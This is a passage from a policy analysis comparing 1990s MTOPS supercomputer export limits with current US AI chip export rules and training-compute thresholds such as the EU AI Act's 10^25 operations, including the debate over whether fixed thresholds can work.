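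The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the changes were meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a company cut the H100 design into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would need a license. The company would need to cut the design into ten pieces to get each below 1,600. Putting the pieces back together on one circuit board would not avoid the limits, because exporters have to rate everything on a board as a single item.

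Density also let officials lower the processing level without restricting many older products. CSET notes that a simple limit of 1,600 would have covered discontinued data center chips and consumer gaming chips, which the government did not want to control.

The same rule extended the license requirement from China and Macau to 43 more countries. It also covered sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. In the 1990s, a company could legally ship a computer of any speed to Western Europe without asking where the buyer's parent company was based.

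### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had much less arithmetic power than the H100 but kept its fast connections. These figures come from Nvidia's specifications, with TPP and PD calculated from them:

| Chip | TPP | PD | Exchange with other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
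| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The H20's TPP of 2,368 was a little over 1 percent below the 2,400 threshold for the lighter procedure. Its density would have been high enough to require an application at 2,400, but at its actual TPP it would have needed a density of 3.2.

The H20 was still a powerful chip for inference, which means running an already trained model. A model writes a reply one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read much of the model from memory. Memory speed therefore often matters more than arithmetic speed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the H20 at 20 percent faster than the H100 for inference, close to its 19 percent advantage in memory bandwidth. The 2023 rule did not count memory speed, an omission GAO had also criticized in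 MTOPS.

IFP argued that the gap had become more serious because developers now used inference to generate training data, train models by trial and error, and let models reason for longer before answering, as well as to serve customers. IFP recommended adding memory bandwidth to the export rules.

In the spring of 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had about 1.3 million H20s on order, worth $16 billion. IFP calculated that a site with about 2,700 of them would count as a supercomputer under the separate control, so the buyers would have needed nearly 500 sites to stay within the rules. IFP thought they were unlikely to spread the chips out this way, since AI developers gain a lot from putting their chips in one place. Soon afterward, Nvidia disclosed that the government had restricted the H20 on these grounds. The government had used the supercomputer control to stop a chip that its chip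 thresholds allowed. That summer it said it would license the H20 after all.

### Licenses for the H200

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that companies could sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. The chips still needed a license, but officials would consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rules therefore now included memory bandwidth, but as part of a ceiling for chips that China might be allowed to buy.

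The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20 but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. The change therefore mattered more for training than for inference.

Sellers had to show that the exports would not delay American orders, and a chip's shipments to China could not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test samples from each shipment, whereas MTOPS ratings had needed no testing.

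Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in a BIS statement (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." BIS did not justify the change by claiming that the chip was uncontrollable, the usual argument for raising the MTOPS limits. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that China could buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make that year. By the reasoning of the 1990s, China's lack of an equivalent supply was a reason to keep the restriction.

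### The rule in force in late 2026

The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19 and deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centers abroad. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

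Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips are going to a data center that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. That is about 760 H200s. Microsoft's Eagle supercomputer, with 14,400 H100s, has 19 times that TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centers as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing the work among them.

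A customer might still rent smaller amounts of computing from several unrelated companies. Tang and Tran had discussed this problem in February, before BIS issued the rule. Some of the experts they consulted thought that if a customer could split a job among ten clusters, the threshold for monitoring might have to be ten times lower. Cloud companies would then need to compare activity across accounts, including those of uninvolved university researchers and startups.

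The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted all countries into tiers, somewhat like the computer rule of 1996. The government had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

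The 2023 chip categories, with their levels of 4,800 and 1,600, still help determine which chips need a license. The January levels affect how officials review applications for China.

### Ordinary processors reach the limits

The MTOPS limits came under pressure partly because ordinary microprocessors kept getting faster. CSET has found an early version of the same pressure on the AI chip limits. BIS apparently did not intend those limits to cover general-purpose processors, the main chips in most computers, but designers have been adding circuits to these processors for the matrix arithmetic that AI models use.

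CSET analyzed more than 900 products and found that three Tachyum processors and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full license for export to China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon data center processors appeared to fall under the lighter procedure. CSET expected this small share of affected products to grow.

The ratings of such processors can also depend on whether the exporter uses the base or boosted clock speed. A hypothetical data center processor might have 64 cores, each completing 2,048 8-bit operations per clock cycle, and an area of 1,500 square millimeters. At a base speed of 1.9 gigahertz, its TPP is 1,992 and its PD is 1.3, so it needs no license. At a boosted speed of 2.9 gigahertz, its TPP is 3,041 and its PD is 2.0, so the lighter procedure applies. CSET used the boosted speed where it could, but noted that BIS had not said which speed exporters should use.

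In the 1990s officials usually dealt with this kind of problem by raising the limit. This time they could exempt general-purpose processors, but CSET warns that China could then use them to run AI models and free its specialized chips for training. If BIS leaves the rule unchanged, CSET expects Intel and AMD to disable the AI circuits in versions for China, as Nvidia did with the connections in the A800.

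### What had changed since the 1990s

The chip limits avoid the weakness that clusters exposed in the MTOPS limits, because a Chinese company building a cluster of H100s needs a license for every chip.

But AI chips are harder to track than the old supercomputers. They look difficult to control by the factors that Goodman and colleagues used in 1995, because they are small and manufacturers sell them by the hundred thousand. IFP describes chip smuggling networks as virtually unchecked. For similar reasons, the US government stopped requiring export licenses for ordinary microprocessors in most cases in 2003.

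Concentrated production makes advanced AI chips easier to control than the ordinary microprocessors that undermined the MTOPS limits. The most advanced AI chips come from a few designers, who depend heavily on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. US rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Even so, IFP reports that Huawei obtained more than two million pieces of advanced silicon from TSMC through shell companies. BIS later required manufacturers to investigate their customers more thoroughly.

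The 2022 rule also restricted equipment for making advanced chips, so that China could not easily replace the chips it could no longer buy. The MTOPS limits had mainly covered finished computers. According to IFP, Huawei's 910C chip reportedly had about 60 percent of the H100's inference performance in 2025, and Huawei might have had enough parts to make only about a million 910Cs.

Officials could also act faster, because BIS can change the chip limits immediately, without the waiting period that the 1997 act imposes for computers. BIS argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. Later events supported this view. IFP says that plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, leaked almost six months before the restrictions took effect in December 2024, and that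 Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

### Does the MTOPS precedent count against chip controls?

James Lewis argues in *H200*, an essay on the failures of export controls, that the AI chip thresholds repeat the pattern. He points out that buyers got around the MTOPS limits by combining less powerful chips, and that officials had to keep updating the limits as chips improved. He adds that the controls gave China another reason to build its own chip industry, which he ranks third in the world by production. He expects the AI chip controls to have the same effect and thinks the United States would gain more by capturing the Chinese market.

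The record of the 1990s supports Lewis's first two points, but the third is harder to establish. By 2002 the controls were blocking very few sales to China, and its leading supercomputers still used Intel processors in 2015. China also had reasons to want its own chips regardless of US restrictions on computers. The restrictions of 2015, which led to the Chinese accelerators in Tianhe-2, are better evidence for his third point.

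IFP draws the opposite lesson from recent events, blaming loopholes, slow updates and weak enforcement. H800s were on the market for nearly seven months before the United States blocked them, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained leading models largely on H800s and H20s. IFP thinks Chinese developers would have advanced much faster with unrestricted access to the best American chips. It quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

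His remark is good evidence that the controls made AI development harder for at least one company, but not of how long they delayed China. IFP's explanation leaves open whether governments can fix the faults quickly enough. Some loopholes came from careless drafting, but designers can always learn from a published limit what to change. Nvidia met the 2022 limit by slowing its chips' connections and the 2023 limit by reducing their arithmetic performance. If BIS restricted memory bandwidth as well, chipmakers could design for that limit too, although each restriction would leave them fewer useful features to keep.

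The H200 decision partly tested Lewis's advice. Roy (2026) notes in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had described China as "rejecting" the chip. Tang and Tran report that Beijing was approving imports selectively, sometimes requiring the buyer to purchase Chinese chips too, and that the American offer did not seem to be changing its plans for self-sufficiency. Lewis could reply that the offer came too late, after three years of restrictions had convinced China that it could not rely on American suppliers.

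## How far does the precedent apply to thresholds on AI training?

Chip thresholds restrict which hardware AI developers can buy. Other rules depend on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and places extra duties on the developer. Those duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports on models above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it on taking office in 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule used the same threshold and is also gone. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, still uses the 10^26 threshold.

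Few authors have compared AI training thresholds with the supercomputer thresholds. Lewis cites MTOPS, but in an argument about chips. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on military uses of AI, mentions American controls on high-performance computing in the 1970s as background. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues against fixed training thresholds by contrasting them with speed limits and the EU's measure of poverty. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend training thresholds and compare them with rules on pollution and large online platforms. Because this literature doesn't compare training thresholds with MTOPS point by point, any such comparison is an inference from the two sets of rules.

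### Distance and speed

| | MTOPS thresholds | EU training threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Operations per second | Total operations |
| Unit | One computer | One model |
| Consequence | License or advance notice; the government can block the sale | Notice to the Commission, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Who calculates | The exporter | The developer |
| Who may change the number | The President, who from 1997 had to report some changes to Congress and wait | The Commission |

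*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has traveled. By the same analogy, MTOPS measured the car's top speed. A computer at the last MTOPS limit of 190,000 would have needed about 1.7 million years to perform 10^25 operations. But slow hardware can perform any number of operations if there is enough of it or it runs for long enough. If each H100 sustains 40 percent of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a model trained with 10^25 operations would take about 29 days on 10,000 H100s or 292 days on 1,000, and would cross the threshold in both cases.

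A threshold on AI training counts every operation used to train a model, whichever machine performs it. It therefore avoids the weakness that did most to defeat the MTOPS limits, which was that a buyer could link ordinary computers that were each under the limit.

Thresholds on individual models leave a similar gap, however. Hooker points out that many commercial products pass a task through several models in turn or combine several models' answers. Each model might be below the threshold while the whole system is more capable than any of them. The rules in 2024 did not make clear whether to add up the models' training compute. Adding it up would raise the same problem that officials had with office networks, because a customer can combine models that different companies have trained.

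### Who does the arithmetic

Developers calculate their own totals, just as exporters calculated their own CTP ratings. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on a family of AI models, shows how this works under one of the EU's methods. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran in seconds, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. For one stage of training a small related model, the calculation was:

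16 × 10,674 × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.30 = 1.15 × 10^20 operations

The larger Thomson model took about 4.6 × 10^23 operations in all, about 5% of the EU threshold, so the developer concluded that the extra duties did not apply.

The answer depended heavily on the last factor. When the developer used shares measured at each stage of training, the total was 2.2 times as high as when it assumed 30 percent throughout. MTOPS ratings had errors of about the same size. Heim and Koessler think such details matter little because the training compute of leading models grows about fourfold a year, much as the rapid rise of the MTOPS limits made rating errors less important. But the details still matter to a developer whose model is close to the threshold.

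Deciding where to start counting is harder. Under the AI Act's preamble, the count includes fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and the production of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because developers fine-tune the same model many times and rarely use more than a small fraction of the original compute for it. Most of Thomson's total came from continued training and reinforcement learning, so the total apparently leaves out the original training of the model the developer started from. A developer who builds on someone else's model can therefore report far less compute than went into the finished model.

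Outsiders can check training compute figures in principle, since cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but in practice they often have to guess. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, has looked for models above the threshold whose compute is undisclosed by searching for test scores as high as those of models known to exceed 10^25 operations. This method estimates compute from capability, the reverse of the law's approach, and as algorithms improve it will increasingly pick out models that never crossed the threshold.

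### What happens above the number

A company whose model takes more than 10^25 operations to train must notify the Commission within two weeks. The company may then argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has comparable capabilities or impact. Exporters had no similar way to escape the license requirement by arguing that a fast computer was harmless.

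The threshold therefore starts an inquiry, so errors do less harm than they did under MTOPS. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold pays for some evaluations, and the Commission can still act on a dangerous model below it. Enforcement can nevertheless be severe. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

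The 1997 notification procedure is the part of the MTOPS system closest to thresholds on AI training. It gave officials useful information about buyers. The inspections that came with it worked less well, because the law required a visit to every machine above a performance level that more and more machines exceeded.

Some proposals for international agreements would go much further than the EU and forbid training above a stated number of operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify numbers. Two would prohibit training above 10^27 operations, one above 10^25 and one above 10^24. The lowest limit would have prohibited training two earlier models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists at 3.3 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

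### Who can change the number

Under the AI Act, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can do this by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. It can also add other indicators. American officials had less freedom, because the 1997 act required them to keep using CTP even after they had lost confidence in it.

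Officials may leave a threshold unchanged even when they have the legal power to update it. The civilian limit for Tier 3 stayed the same for more than three years in the 1990s, although the President could have raised it without waiting for Congress. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, according to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's guide to the law's timetable. But *Beyond Training* (2026), published that September, still gives the threshold as 10^25.

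### When a model below the threshold catches up

Better algorithms reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to regulating AI through computing. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms contribute as much every nine months as doubling the compute budget would. At that rate, the number of operations needed for a fixed capability falls by 60 percent a year.

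Suppose a developer trains a model with C operations, where C is above the EU threshold. The time until a new model just under 10^25 can match it is:

months = 9 × log₂(C ÷ 10^25)

| Compute of the original model | Time until a model below 10^25 matches it |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 9 months |
| 5 × 10^25 | 21 months |
| 10^26 | 30 months |
| 3 × 10^26 | 44 months |

The training compute in the last row is close to what *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates for the largest training runs of 2026. On these assumptions, by about 2030 a developer could reproduce the capabilities of the resulting models without crossing the EU threshold.

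The nine-month figure is an average from past research on image classifiers and language models. If the compute requirement halves every 18 months, all the times in the table double. The calculation also leaves out improvements made after the main training run, which can have the same effect as using five to 20 times as much training compute. A fivefold gain would let a model trained with 10^25 operations immediately match an unimproved model trained with 5 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler reply that developers can improve the larger model in the same ways, and that some of these methods work better on larger models. The smaller model would then match the larger one only until the larger one was improved too.

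Goodman and colleagues had described the same decline in military computing. That decline weakens a threshold whether it is used to trigger scrutiny or to deny someone a computer.

### When too many models cross it

A growing number of models exceed the threshold, even as some capabilities fall below it. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. He thought few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many companies, including European ones, had spent more than $10 million.

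Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, at about $7 million in 2024, and of 10^26 at about $70 million. They also cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continues, the cost of reaching the EU threshold will fall below $2 million by 2029. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, so cheaper hardware alone could not have brought small companies under the law.

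Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will cross each threshold. They projected the world's total AI compute, assuming growth of about 4.1 times a year, and assigned 40 percent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. They divided the training share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when most of the compute went to models close in size to the largest.

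| | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Models above 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

These totals are not forecasts of the Commission's caseload, because they include models that developers may never offer in Europe and image and video generators that the rules may not cover. They leave out companies that may take on duties by modifying another developer's model. The database also lacks some less prominent models.

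The largest training runs may have grown more slowly in recent years than the forecast assumes. Kumar and Manning give 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023. The 2026 estimate of 3 × 10^26 is six times as high, but growth at the long-run rate of 3.5 times a year would have made it 43 times as high. If this slower growth continues, fewer models will cross the thresholds than the median forecast suggests.

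Even so, the number of qualifying models is likely to strain the regulator. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Under the median forecast, that would mean between four and five models per person by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with many qualifying models or raise their thresholds.

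Raising the threshold would make the other problem worse. To keep catching the capabilities that a 10^25 model has today, the Commission would have to lower the number as algorithms improve. To keep the caseload stable, it would have to raise the number along with the largest training runs:

| Years from now | Threshold that follows a fixed capability | Threshold that follows the largest training runs |
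|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 4.3 × 10^26 |

The last column uses the trend of 3.5 times a year. At the slower pace since 2023, the value in that column would be only 6 × 10^25 after three years, still almost 100 times the figure beside it. American officials faced a similar choice in the 1990s and raised the MTOPS limits to match the market.

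A single increase to 10^26 would spare the Commission many routine cases. If the compute needed to match a given model halves every nine months, the increase would also let a developer match that model 30 months sooner without crossing the threshold.

### Other ways below the threshold

A developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. The AI Act's preamble counts the computing used to produce such data toward the threshold, but it does not mention the computing used to train the larger model. The MTOPS thresholds faced no close equivalent of this problem, because copying a fast computer's results did not make a slow one faster. However, the larger model must exist first, and if it crossed the threshold, regulators may have examined its capabilities before a smaller model acquired them.

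Spreading training over many sites mainly makes it harder to detect, since the operations count toward the legal threshold wherever they take place. Even so, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* describes this as a severe challenge for regulators.

A more fundamental difficulty is that a training total leaves out the computing a model uses when it runs. A model can perform better, without more training, by working through a problem at length or by producing many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that would require 10^26 training operations in a model that answers directly might require only 10^24 in one that uses such methods. The training total could therefore be a poor guide to what the finished system can do. Neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American order attached any duty to computing used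 when a model runs.

The 1990s rules had a similar gap because buyers could add processors to a computer after its export. Officials could have rated each computer at its largest possible size, as Goodman, Wolcott and Homer proposed, but a model has no such maximum because a user can always pay for more attempts at a problem.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes, however, that the gains from additional run-time computing eventually level off, and that a model as capable as GPT-4 might not be able to use 100,000 times as much. The user also has to pay for that computing on every task, while training is a single expense. The paper still describes run-time scaling as a threat to the whole approach of training thresholds. Counting run-time computing toward a threshold would make a model's legal status depend on how each customer used it, which a developer could not know before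 release.

### The case that the precedent condemns fixed thresholds

Hooker calls the current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." She argues first that the relationship between compute and performance is changing, because cleaner data, better training methods and new designs let developers get more from the same number of operations. On one public leaderboard, the best daily score among models with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years.

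This evidence is indirect because it concerns a model's size, not its training compute, and a developer can spend a great many operations training a small model on a large amount of text. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 as its leading model, fits her argument better. Two public models had exceeded 10^26 operations by that April, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses a figure of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. If that figure is right, the California threshold would have missed one of the most capable models of its year.

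Hooker also doubts that anyone can tell how much compute makes a model risky. Researchers can predict fairly well how additional compute reduces a model's errors in continuing a text, but their predictions of its practical abilities are often wrong. She found no justification in any of the policies for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. Executive Order 14110's lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences illustrates the difficulty of locating risk this way. One such model was soon trained with six times that much compute, yet it did not appear to be much more dangerous than its predecessors.

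The history of the MTOPS limits supports her on this point, since the Clinton administration never found a speed below which computers were militarily harmless. A limit with no stated link to harm is hard to defend as technology advances. Officials then tend to rely on the easiest evidence to get, which in the 1990s was industry's account of what it was about to sell.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that companies already want to reduce their computing costs, and that a threshold gives them another reason to find efficient methods. The law firm Cravath warns that more efficient designs may make legal definitions based on training compute unsustainable. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which supports regulating AI through hardware, also expects technical progress to erode many such measures over time.

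Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically, so that regulators examine the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, the AI company where she worked, also recommends thresholds that change over time. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that such a rule would give regulators a steadier number of models to review. They forecast that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. SemiAnalysis reports that the AI Diffusion Rule had a similar mechanism, which tied its threshold to the largest model with publicly available weights.

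A moving threshold has the same drawback as the Top500 proposal for supercomputers. It stops covering a model once enough others overtake it, even if the model is as dangerous as before.

### The case that it does not

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute is correlated with a model's errors, errors with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is loose. They defend the threshold as a first filter, which should determine which models developers and regulators examine. The results of that examination should then determine most of the safety measures. On this view, Hooker's evidence that compute is a poor measure of danger is not a reason to reject the threshold, because nobody should use the threshold as a final measure.

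A first filter needs a quantity that developers can estimate before training begins. Capability tests address the real concern more directly, but developers can run them only on a model that already exists. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that evaluators can reach different results with different tests, and that proving a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing it has one. The Bureau of Industry and Security had similar reasons for preferring a calculated rating to benchmarks.

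Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the most advanced models, which have consistently used the most training compute. The GPT-5 figure suggests that this pattern is no longer reliable, at least for thresholds as high as 10^26. The problem would not have arisen in the EU, where GPT-5 was well above the threshold.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also gives a reason to doubt that regulators must keep controlling capabilities that are no longer at the frontier. It predicts that developers with the most computing will stay ahead as algorithms improve, and will use their lead to build defenses. If so, regulating only the most capable models at any given time would be enough. In its example, defenders would have 44 months before a capability from the largest 2026 models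 reached developers below the EU threshold. The argument depends on someone using that time well. In 2000, GAO similarly suggested that the Defense Department plan countermeasures to the computers it could no longer control, but nothing came of it.

Supporters of this approach generally want the number to rise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favors a threshold of 10^26 that increases over time and affects only a few companies. Heim and Koessler think that society may learn to manage the risks of today's models, which would justify raising the number, but that better algorithms may justify lowering it. They read the AI Act as referring to the most advanced models at any given time. On that reading, the Act's 10^25 threshold should already have been raised, since the largest training runs are now about 30 times as big.

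*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests using capability tests to recalibrate the threshold regularly. These tests would supply the kind of evidence that GAO repeatedly asked for and officials never collected. If they showed that models at 10^25 posed little danger, the Commission could raise the threshold on that basis rather than because of its workload.

The MTOPS precedent is therefore a weak argument against a threshold that triggers notice and testing, provided the regulator keeps up with the cases, but a much stronger one against a permanent ban above a fixed number. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every nine months, a ban that starts at 10^24 operations would have to be lowered to about 6 × 10^22 within three years to keep denying the same capability. That much computing costs about $44,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. Thousands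 of companies and universities could afford it, so training on that scale would be very hard to control, in the terms Goodman and colleagues used for computers.
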